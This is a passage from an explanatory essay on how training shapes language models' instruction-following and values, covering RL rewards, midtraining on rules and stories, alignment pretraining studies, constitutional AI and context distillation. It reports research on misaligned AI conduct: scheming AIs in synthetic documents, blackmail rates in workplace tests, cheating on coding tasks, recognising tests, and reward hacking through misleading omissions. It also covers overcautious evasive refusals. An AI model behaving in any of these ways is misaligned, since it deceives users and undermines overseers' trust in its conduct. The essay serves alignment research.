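When the reward also counts quality, a poor answer that meets the constraints gets a lower reward than a good answer that meets them. With this reward, the model scored 31.6 on a test of general helpfulness, compared with 21.3 when the reward covered constraints alone, but it scored only 30 on IFBench. "Following instructions" therefore covers more than one disposition, and the reward influences how a model balances the literal wording of a request against its purpose. For example, a program can check that an assistant never calls a refurbished laptop new. If training rewarded only that, the assistant might learn to say nothing about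 the laptop's history, which would still mislead the customer.

### What pretraining already provides

RL can only reinforce what a model sometimes produces. Pyatkin and colleagues found that RL worked almost as well on base models as on models that had already learned to follow instructions. After RL, a base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 87.8 on IFEval, compared with 89.1 for the instruction-tuned version. The base model must have met some constraints before RL, though perhaps partly by accident, since a short answer meets a length limit even if the limit didn't influence it.

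Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found stronger evidence that the disposition to follow instructions is already partly present in base models. They fine-tuned two base models on 1,030 good responses to varied requests, with every request replaced by an empty string, so the training data showed what an assistant's answers look like but not which request each one answered. Another model then compared the fine-tuned models' responses with those of models given ordinary instruction tuning, which uses requests and responses together. Equally good models would each win half the comparisons. The models trained on responses alone won about 43%, whereas the original base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

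The researchers' explanation is that a base model already matches answers to requests, but gives all such answers a very low probability. To test this, they took pairs of requests and asked whether a model gave the right response a higher probability than a response that belonged to the other request:

p(right response | request) > p(other response | request)

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the base version of Meta's Llama 2 and for 77.4% after instruction tuning. The other model's figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, so instruction tuning did not improve the matching in either model.

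An example with invented numbers shows how training on responses alone could then be enough. Suppose a prompt asks whether a laptop is new, and a base model has three possible continuations: a list of further questions (probability 0.95), an honest answer about the laptop (0.04), and a recipe for tiramisu (0.01). Training on responses makes anything that looks like an assistant's answer more likely, say by a factor of 100 relative to the list of questions. The relative weights become 0.95, 4 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.16, 0.67 and 0.17. The honest answer is now the most likely continuation, although training never connected it to the question. It is still four times as likely as the recipe, as it was before training.

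Fine-tuning can teach a model to follow instructions even when the training examples don't look like an assistant's answers. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on a single narrow task and tested them on general requests. Models trained only on maths word problems won 24% and 30% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned models, and models trained only on poems won about 22%. When asked how the American states got their names, the poetry model answered in prose, describing geographical features and early settlers. Models trained on chess games were an exception, answering almost everything with a chess game.

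Finally, the researchers tested a base model without training it. They multiplied its probabilities by those of a tiny hand-written program with three rules. The rules steadily raised the probability of ending the answer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens. One of these tokens was "I", which the program made less likely because the base model tended to begin mistaken refusals with it. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about ten times its rate without them.

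These results have two weaknesses. First, developers increasingly include instructions and responses in pretraining corpora, and nobody outside Meta knows whether Llama 2 was trained on such data. The other model, OLMo, is better evidence because its developers did not deliberately include any, although its web text must still contain many questions and answers. Second, the models' answers were worse than those from ordinary instruction tuning. A 24% win rate is far above a base model's but far below the 50% that would indicate equality, and even training on all the responses left the models somewhat behind.

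The results still show that "models learn to follow instructions from reward" is too narrow. The models in these experiments received no reward, and those trained on responses alone received no instructions either. The dependence argument still holds, because the disposition to follow instructions came from a different kind of learning earlier on, mostly text prediction. Later training strengthens the disposition, makes it usable, and affects which instructions it covers.

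### When reasoning training weakens obedience

Later training can also weaken the disposition to follow instructions. Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often with RL that rewards only a correct final answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects obedience, using a benchmark called MathIF. It has 420 maths problems, each with one to three checkable constraints, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the problems.

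A low score doesn't show that reasoning training caused it, so Fu and colleagues also trained four models themselves and tested them before and after the training. The table gives the results for a base version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights. SFT here means training the model to imitate another model's long solutions.

| Training | Problems with every constraint met | Average score on maths tests |
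|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6 |
| SFT on long solutions | 7.9% | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL for correct answers | 7.6% | 32.8 |
| RL for correct answers | 10.5% | 28.4 |
| RL, with a small extra reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8 |

The model improved at maths each time and got worse at following constraints. Imitation caused a larger loss than RL, so the loss isn't specific to learning from reward. The extra reward for separating the reasoning from the answer prevented most of the loss, but maths scores were somewhat lower. This is only moderately strong evidence, because the model followed few constraints to begin with. The fall from 16.0% to 7.9% is 34 problems out of 420, and the other three models never lost more than nine. Those smaller losses could partly be due to chance, although nearly all the changes went in the same direction.

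Part of the loss in obedience may have little to do with the model's disposition to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues found that models followed constraints less often when their reasoning was longer, perhaps because the constraints were then further from the answer. They tested this by repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model was already disposed to follow many of the constraints it had broken. In another experiment, they continued RL on a small reasoning model with different limits on response length. A limit of about 1,000 tokens slightly improved obedience and lowered the maths score, while a limit of about 8,000 did the reverse.

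A model may follow instructions in one part of its output and not another. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six reasoning models the same instructions, once for the final answer and once for the reasoning before it. On average, the models complied in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of reasoning texts. None of them reasoned entirely in capital letters when told to. The comparison doesn't include the models at an earlier stage of training, so it can't show that training eroded their obedience. A plausible explanation for the gap is that developers had seldom trained the models to obey instructions about their reasoning. Fine-tuning one model on examples of reasoning that did obey raised its rate from 11% to 27%, which fits that explanation, though the model still didn't comply most of the time.

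The weakness in final answers is at least partly reversible. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mixture of constrained requests, maths problems and science questions. Its IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.7, and its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0. Its scores on the two hardest maths tests fell slightly, so the improvement may have involved some loss of mathematical ability.

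Some of their constraints, such as writing in the style of a particular author, were too vague for a program to check. To reward these, the researchers had the model answer each request with and without the constraint. They labelled the answer written with the constraint as meeting it and the other as failing it, then trained a reward model on these labels. This works only if the model already tends to follow such constraints, which it evidently did, because the labels agreed closely with human judgements. The reward for following instructions therefore depended on the model's existing tendency to follow them.

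### From the text of a rule to conduct

So far the instruction has been in the prompt. When a developer puts a rule into the training data instead, the model has to follow it later without seeing it in the prompt. Cook and colleagues studied what a model needs to do this, using the invented Python functions mentioned earlier. One of them, Blaankle, doubles a number and returns the absolute value. In the test, the model is given a function's name and an input and must give the output.

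The researchers call the loss on a function's code the declarative loss and the loss on its output the execution loss. They had 100 practice functions, each with its code and 30 worked examples, and 100 test functions for which the model only ever saw the code. They combined these in two curricula:

- In the proactive curriculum, the model first trains with both losses on the practice functions, then with the declarative loss on the code of the test functions. It learns how code relates to behaviour before it meets the new code.
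- In the retroactive curriculum, the model first trains with the declarative loss on the code of all 200 functions, then with the execution loss on the practice functions. It learns how to use the code it has already stored.

Every model scored zero before training because the functions were new. Training on only one stage of the proactive curriculum left accuracy on the test functions at or near zero. After both stages, Qwen3-14B gave the right output 37% of the time.

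A little calculus shows what the practice might change. Let η be the size of a training step. A small step that reduces the declarative loss for a function changes the execution loss for that function by approximately

change in execution loss ≈ −η · (∇L_declarative · ∇L_execution)

The expression in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is near zero, training on the code makes the code more likely but leaves the behaviour as it was. If the sum is positive, the behaviour improves too. Cook and colleagues suggest that the first stage of the proactive curriculum makes the sum positive, so that the update for a rule comes to resemble the update that examples of the behaviour would have produced.

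In the earlier comparison, where training on one function's code worked as well as training on 100 worked examples, all the models had already been through that first stage. This makes the comparison fair, but the first stage itself used 3,000 worked examples, so a developer with only a few functions to teach might not need fewer examples overall. The order of training also matters less than these results suggest. When the researchers mixed all the data into a single stage and repeated the test functions' code many times, a Llama model came close to its two-stage accuracy.

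The researchers used the retroactive curriculum to compare ways of learning to use stored rules. With SFT, the model at first memorised the worked examples and only later became able to run functions it knew from code alone. With RL, it learned to run them sooner and more reliably. On one Llama model they also tried DPO, which did much better than SFT but worse than RL. DPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and RL also learns from the model's own fresh attempts, so both of these may have contributed to the differences. The result is hard to class as either instruction or experience, because the model learned what each test function does from text but could act on that knowledge only after training on other functions. Rewarded attempts were the most effective form of that training.

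How the researchers wrote the rules also mattered. The method worked poorly unless they varied the wording of the request before each piece of code. Models also learned less from English descriptions of the functions than from code, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

In an experiment by Cook and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o learned ciphers best from rules and examples together. The ciphers replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When the model was trained on examples in which some shifts, such as 13 places, were much more common than others, as they are on the web, it did worse on the rarer shifts. Training on the cipher's code, after practice on ordinary programming problems, gave more even results across shifts, and training on both the code and the examples gave the best results. The code corrected the bias from the examples, while seeing examples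 also helped the model apply the code. In another experiment, models learned to write valid sentences in invented grammars from rules they had seen only in training. This took two stages of training, and models given only one stage produced valid sentences about as often as stringing words together at random would.

These experiments support the dependence argument for training data, a case the regress couldn't settle. The text of a rule had little effect unless the model had learned how to map rules to conduct. The experiments also limit what the argument can show. The model learned the mapping from one set of functions and the content of new rules from another, so an experimenter can teach the mapping once and then change the rules. Comparing two rules this way is well posed if the mapping stays the same. Comparing a rule with 100 examples is also well posed, but the answer holds only for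 a model that has had the same preparation.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to values. A function has one correct output for each input, whereas "never mislead a customer" leaves the model to judge whether silence about a laptop's scratched lid is misleading. The tests also measured whether a model could apply a rule when asked for the output, but a model that holds a value has to apply it unasked, even when calling the laptop "brand new" would sell it. All the models in the main experiments had also been through instruction tuning before they saw an invented function, so the practice stage probably extended a mapping that already existed. Model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents about how it should behave before showing it examples of the behaviour, comes closer to testing this with values.

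## Rules and stories in the text a model is pretrained on

The models that learned invented Python functions could act on a new rule only after practice with other rules and their applications. Pretraining gives a model a lot of similar practice with values. A web corpus contains rules, in laws, codes of conduct, advice and scripture. It also contains stories about what people did and what happened as a result, in memoirs, novels and forum posts. The two often appear on the same page, as when someone on a forum confesses to having read a partner's messages and others reply with rules about privacy. Both have therefore influenced the weights before a developer adds a rule or a reward.

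### What a model can learn from a promise

Suppose a corpus contains the rule "keep a promise even when something better comes up" and a post by a woman who promised to mind her brother's café one Saturday but went to a concert instead. The café stayed shut, and her brother stopped asking her for help.

To predict the text of a rule such as "Keep your promises even if you get a better offer," a model has to connect promises with obligation and treat a better offer as no excuse for breaking them. The rule covers many cases, but a model could learn to complete the sentence without learning what breaking a promise looks like.

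A model can learn a general rule from the post even though the post doesn't state one. Suppose that, just before the last sentence, the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the brother losing trust in his sister. Its loss on that outcome is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the model learns in training that people rely less on those who let them down, the probability might rise to 0.6, and the loss would fall to 0.51. The same change would lower the loss on thousands of other stories.

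Neither text requires the model to favour keeping promises. Predicting a con man's emails takes knowledge of how con men break them, so a base model learns the conduct of many kinds of character at once. Which conduct it produces depends on the prompt. In a simplified form,

p(keeps promise | prompt) = Σ_c p(c | prompt) · p(keeps promise | c)

where c ranges over kinds of character. Suppose a prompt that describes an AI assistant evokes a reliable helper with probability 0.7 and a schemer with probability 0.3, and that the helper keeps 95% of promises and the schemer 20%. The model then keeps about 73% of its promises. If further text raises the helper's share to 0.9, the figure becomes 88%, although neither character has become more honest. A real network need not store characters separately, but the formula separates two things that training can change: which character the prompt evokes,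 and how that character acts.

Many texts combine a rule with a story. In the Grimms' tale of the frog king, a princess promises to be a frog's companion if he fetches her golden ball, then runs off once she has it. When the frog comes to the door, her father tells her that she must do what she promised. The model learns to predict the father's rule from the events before it, and to predict the events after it partly from the rule. The moral and the plot don't agree very well, because the frog turns into a prince after the princess loses patience and throws him at a wall.

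Researchers find rules and stories hard to separate even when they write the text themselves. For some of their experiments with the fictional shipping charter, Baines and colleagues generated some documents with worked cases and others with only descriptions. One pair of company memos covers a rule that breaks ties in favour of the crew with more deferrals. The worked memo recounts how an operator picked the wrong crew and a supervisor corrected the record. The descriptive memo explains the rule's purpose, but it also gives the example of a crew with three deferrals and a crew with one, and explains which must come first.

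Even this incomplete separation reduced the effect of midtraining. The researchers midtrained models on all seven rules for choosing a crew, then fine-tuned them on examples that depended on only five. Midtraining raised the rate at which one model followed the other two rules from 19% to 53%, and a second model's rate from 26% to 37%. Both models gained less when descriptions replaced the worked cases for those two rules. A model therefore seems to apply a rule it has learned from text more often if some of the text shows the rule in use.

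### Changing the text about AI

The effect of stories and rules in an ordinary corpus is hard to measure because nobody can pretrain a large model twice on the whole web, once with promises and once without. Text about AI, however, is a small enough part of the corpus that researchers can vary it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

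One model trained on the ordinary text. Another trained on that text after a blocklist had removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, roughly 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They are mostly narrated experience, with some general reasoning mixed in.

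The test had 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and none for the rest. The table shows the share of misaligned answers before any fine-tuning.

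| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Bad examples had little effect here, and 51% is about what a model would score by choosing at random. Timing also mattered. When the researchers added synthetic documents only during the final billion tokens of training, the bad examples raised the misalignment rate to 74% and the good ones lowered it to 1%, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which adds documents about compassion after a Llama model's main pretraining, offers a possible reason, suggesting that the material a model learns last may be more salient.

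The researchers then fine-tuned the models identically on about two million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With no system prompt, the model with good examples chose misaligned answers 13% of the time and the ordinary model 35%. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 22. With a system prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9% and 34%.

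Before fine-tuning, the model that received bad examples throughout training gave more misaligned answers than the ordinary model, but afterwards it gave fewer, 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The reversal did not occur when the bad examples came only late in training, so their effect depended both on when they appeared and on the fine-tuning that followed.

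The questions without matching documents are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look, because the same language model wrote all the questions in the same format. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, demonstrate the problem by fine-tuning Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on rewritten versions of half the questions in a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, but didn't rise on a different test of similar skills. The second test was very hard for the model, which makes the contrast less certain. Still, a model could improve in the same way on a whole family of questions about AI without becoming more trustworthy when doing actual work.

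### Documents and stories about Claude

Anthropic's experiments used tests much further from the training text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. In simulated workplace scenarios, this model misbehaved considerably less than one trained without the stories. The stories were not written to resemble those scenarios.

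A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with many positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result doesn't show how much the rules and the stories each contributed. The researchers came closer to isolating the effect of stories when they added about 12,000 stories about psychological health to the earlier data, which cut misalignment rates by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In these stories, characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism or stay calm in difficult conversations, and the text narrates their thoughts as well as their actions. The researchers are unsure whether the focus on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

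Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction, and both worked far worse than the documents about high-stakes choices. One was about 880 million tokens of public-domain classics rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The other was nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with a special symbol for a name. Much of the fiction was plot and scenery, the virtuous character often had a minor part, and the situations rarely resembled the test. The stories about the named being did help when the prompt told the model that it was that being, which fits the idea that a model learns how particular characters behave.

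Quantity can't explain why Anthropic's 14 million tokens worked better. Its stories may have helped because they were about how an AI makes decisions, but its models and tests also differed from the other team's. Neither team compared stories with rules of the same length and subject.

Kutasov and colleagues made a closer comparison of two formats for the same content. They took documents about Claude's values and turned each into a chat, with a user's question and an answer that lightly rephrased the document. Each document described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to do, or what Claude prefers. For all three types, models trained on documents were better than models trained on chats at recalling the constitution and avoiding false claims about it. On open-ended questions about values, the advantage was slight.

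Their explanation is that pretraining has accustomed the model to absorbing facts from documents, whereas chat data mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. A chat in which the assistant states an unfamiliar fact could teach the model that the fact is true, or that assistants make things up when asked about the topic. The explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it directly. If it is right, earlier training determines how well each format works, and documents work better because the model has already learned from so many of them.

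Models that learned Claude's values did not fully adopt them. After this training, they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed such a gap. In the formula's terms, a model may have learned how Claude acts without treating every prompt as addressed to Claude. Still, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably learned more than how to recite it.

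### Why Anthropic and OpenAI disagree

OpenAI's researchers tested whether the effect that Tice and colleagues found persists after a model is trained to reason. They used a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They midtrained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and gave a third copy no midtraining. They then trained all three with SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

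On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences than in the original study. On more realistic chat tests, the two midtrained copies usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. The copy trained on bad examples scored highest on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient, so that it mattered less whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

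The three studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Using the questions from Tice and colleagues, OpenAI reproduced their result, and both teams found that documents about misbehaviour can leave a model better behaved after further training. On OpenAI's blackmail test, the copy trained on good examples did better than the copy trained on bad ones, and the midtrained copies did substantially better than the baseline, which partly agrees with Anthropic's findings. The studies mainly disagree about whether documents about good behaviour improve conduct more widely after RL.

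| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs in high-stakes situations | Claude's constitution and character | Documents from Tice and colleagues |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT, then RL for harmlessness | SFT, then RL for reasoning, with no safety data |
| Tests furthest from the documents | Two-choice questions | Workplace scenarios and automated audits | Realistic chats and agentic tasks |
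| Effect after later training | Smaller but clear | Clear | Little or none on most tests |

One possible explanation is that Anthropic's documents described a single named character and its reasons in detail, whereas OpenAI's described many different AIs in particular predicaments. A model could learn from OpenAI's documents what an AI does when it finds a flaw in another system's code, but little about how to treat a user who wants medical advice.

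The difference in later training could matter just as much. In Anthropic's test of persistence, all the models went through RL in environments that targeted harmlessness. The models trained on constitution documents started ahead of the baseline and stayed ahead, even when they had the same fine-tuning data. That RL encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. OpenAI's RL rewarded correct answers, and nothing in it maintained the documents' effect.

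Baines and colleagues have some evidence that the kind of later training matters. They started from the same midtrained model and used different methods to teach it the same shipping tasks, which were ambiguous because cost and the charter favoured the same crew. Midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% over a control when the model learned from example answers, but by only 8% when it learned by RL without written reasoning. RL itself could therefore partly explain OpenAI's result, although Anthropic's gains did survive RL.

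The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI's researchers say 340 million tokens may have been too few, but that is about 24 times as much text as the stories that had a clear effect at Anthropic. They also say the documents may make a model better at recognising a test. If so, some of the improvement in any of these studies could be limited to how the model behaves when tested.

Anthropic combined documents about its own assistant with RL for harmlessness, while OpenAI combined documents about unrelated AIs with RL for reasoning. Telling which difference mattered would require trying all four combinations of documents and RL with the same model and tests. Until then, OpenAI's result is good evidence against relying on documents about unrelated AIs without safety training, but weak evidence against documents in general.

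### What later training starts from

Most research on a model's values begins after pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues, who found that SFT set most of the stances they measured, define the effect of a training stage on a topic T as

drift = v_after(T) − v_before(T)

where v(T) is the model's average stance on the topic. Their finding is therefore about changes. It doesn't imply that the base models had no stances to begin with, and the researchers deliberately left values from pretraining for later work.

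In the training stages studied, the models' answers closely matched their data. About 72% of the relevant answers in the dataset of real conversations were neutral, and 67% of those in the other dataset were supportive. The common preference datasets usually had little effect, but there were exceptions. On climate change, for example, one variant of DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

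The starting point also influenced what later training could do. With their own dataset, in which the preferred and rejected answers took opposite sides, the researchers found that DPO strengthened a stance the model already favoured but only partly reversed it. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, barely moved the model in either direction. One reason is that PPO, as used here, maximises the average of

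r(x, y) − β · log[ p_θ(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, p_θ is the probability the current model assigns to the response, and p_SFT is the probability the model assigned to it after SFT. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a smaller β allows larger changes. How much RL changes a model's values therefore depends partly on β, which the developer chooses.

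Base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, increasingly learn from assistant-like data, so starting from one may not avoid these complications. Tice and colleagues, for example, included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that their "base" models would be familiar with the format of the test.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data, including a 1% sample of the text from before fine-tuning, for items equivalent to the problems in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions. Using a language model to judge the matches, they found at least one equivalent for every problem in each dataset they searched. One match was a documented function for flattening nested lists, which is also a task in the benchmark. Their evidence concerns code, but it shows that the text behind a base model already contains examples of someone doing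 what a task requires. The sample came from Dolmino, the collection that Baines and colleagues used as neutral text for their control models. Dolmino is neutral about their fictional charter, but that doesn't make it neutral about following instructions or about values.

Removing the value-laden text wouldn't solve the problem. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI, the model still chose misaligned answers 31% of the time. A rate of 50% would suggest indifference, so the model must have drawn on other text, perhaps about employees, rulers or servants. A corpus without values would have to leave out most of what people write about what they do and why. A model trained on it would struggle to predict human conduct and could hardly understand a rule about promises.

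There is therefore no value-free model on which to measure the effect of instruction or experience. Any measured effect is a change to a model already trained on a mixture of rules, stories and examples, and its size depends on that mixture and on how one measures it. The same good examples lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 9% in the model pretrained on ordinary text, and from 31% to 4% in the model pretrained without most AI text. The first model improved more in percentage points (36 against 27), but the second improved more in odds, the ratio of misaligned to aligned answers, which fell by a factor of about ten, compared with eight in the first.

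Researchers can still compare runs that start from the same weights, even without a zero baseline. As with the Python functions, though, the result is specific to that starting model, and pretraining on a different corpus could change it.

### Reading about consequences

One objection is that stories don't belong in a discussion of experience, because reading about a consequence is different from undergoing it. A person can read many accounts of broken promises without ever losing a friend's trust by breaking one.

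The objection is right about the training signal. The café story is the same whether the model, in the woman's position, would have opened the café or gone to the concert, whereas an RL score depends on what the model did. A story's consequences are also only those its author remembered or invented, and people seldom post about promises they kept without incident. Rewards can correct a false impression from such texts, although a bad scorer can also create one. These are good reasons to keep narrated experience separate from the model's own.

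The objection would go too far if "undergoing" meant feeling the loss. RL works whether or not the model feels anything, so feeling can't explain why RL is effective where stories are not.

The objection also doesn't give us a learner that starts without values. Suppose a shop rewards its AI assistant for telling a customer that a refurbished laptop is new. The model has already learned from many accounts of salesmen who lied, including men who would cheat anyone and honest men who gave in once under pressure. The reward makes the lie more likely, but how the assistant then treats a supplier may depend on which kind of salesman the reward also makes it more likely to act like.

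## Turning rules into feedback and feedback into rules

A program that checks an answer for the word "new" can't determine whether a shop's assistant has misled a customer, so developers often write down a rule, such as "do not mislead a customer to close a sale", and have another language model judge answers against it. The assistant may never read the rule, even though its training depends on it. Developers can also use the rule to produce example answers. They can turn experience into rules too, by having a model write rules based on what happened when it acted.

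### From a rule to a score

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known early version of this method at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional AI*. To train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, they wrote 16 short principles about harm and used them in two stages. In the supervised stage, a model answered requests designed to elicit something harmful, then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, without the principles or criticisms.

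The RL stage turned the principles into scores. For the laptop, the procedure would go like this:

1. The assistant writes two answers to a customer who asks whether the laptop is new. One says that it is refurbished. The other says that it "works like new" and changes the subject.
2. A feedback model reads the conversation, the rule and both answers, and chooses the better one. Suppose it gives the plain answer a probability of 0.85 and the evasive one 0.15.
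3. These probabilities become the label for the pair. A reward model learns from many such labels, and RL then proceeds as it would with human preferences.

The text of the rule appears only in step 2. In the original experiments, each comparison used one principle drawn at random, so the reward model learned a blend of all 16 principles.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair to those assistants, because their labels came from workers who had tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", whereas the workers in the final test had instructions to prefer replies that engaged with the request. Human feedback also depends on the rules given to the people who provide it.

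Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer, often written for one particular prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give a common formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, c_k is one of the criteria, s is the score a judge gives the answer on that criterion, and w_k is the criterion's weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of generality, since the constitution gives the criteria that matter overall and the rubric gives those that matter for a particular prompt.

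A rubric for the laptop question might look like this, with invented weights and two possible answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing false about the laptop | 3 | Met | Met |
| Tells the customer that it is refurbished | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions the warranty | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 5 | 5 |

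Answer B misleads the customer by omission, but it earns the same reward as answer A, which is honest but rather curt. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that this can happen whenever developers add up points, because different combinations of met criteria can give the same total. A higher weight on disclosure would separate these two answers, but the developer would have to anticipate the problem.

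Some criteria are also easier to learn than others. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small RL run on complicated requests, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The number of validation answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The answers improved most on style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts. If rubrics for honesty work the same way, the assistant could learn the friendly tone well before it learns to disclose anything.

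The grader's mistakes get into the reward too. Bai and colleagues found that even their largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although its rewritten answers were usually less harmful. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results. Assistants that trained for too long became overly harsh, or included phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to hostile prompts, probably because the reward model gave such phrases high scores. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, so changing a rule's wording can change how an assistant behaves even if it is never shown the rule.

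### From a rule to a demonstration

A developer can also put the rule in the prompt while a model writes answers, then train the model to give the same answers without the rule. This is context distillation. Its objective is to

minimise KL( p_old(· | rule, x) ‖ p_new(· | x) )

The prompt x is the customer's question. The first term, p_old(· | rule, x), is the set of probabilities that the original model, with its weights frozen, gives to all possible answers when the rule stands above the question. The second, p_new(· | x), is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to the same answers without the rule. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets differ:

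KL = Σ_y p_old(y | rule, x) · log [ p_old(y | rule, x) / p_new(y | x) ]

The divergence is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. The assistant from the first section can give only two answers and is honest with probability 0.2. If the rule raises that to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Training reduces it by moving the probability of an honest answer without the rule from 0.2 towards 0.9. The full objective averages the divergence over many prompts.

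Because p_old is fixed, training can only change the part of the sum that contains p_new. That part, −Σ_y p_old(y | rule, x) · log p_new(y | x), is the usual SFT loss, averaged over answers the old model gives under the rule. A developer can therefore approximate context distillation by sampling answers with the rule in the prompt, deleting the rule, and fine-tuning on the remaining prompts and answers.

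Context distillation raises the probability of the answers that a rule produces, whereas training on the rule's text raises the probability of the text itself. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which introduced context distillation, illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't start its next text with 64, though it picks up the pattern if someone begins counting.

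The method works on examples as well as rules. The context in that first paper was a set of 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and human raters preferred the model that kept them in its prompt over the distilled model in only about 53% of comparisons. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) distilled task instructions, explanations and worked examples in *Learning by Distilling Context*. Their model scored 9.0 on a set of language tasks without instructions and 43.4 with the instructions in its prompt. After distillation it scored 34.7 without them, so it kept about three quarters of the benefit. Each task's instructions included four examples, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the general description.

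Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, swap the two terms in the divergence. This makes the method a form of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher is the frozen model with the rule in its prompt. Minimising this reversed divergence amounts to RL in which each answer has the score

log p_old(y | rule, x) − log p_new(y | x)

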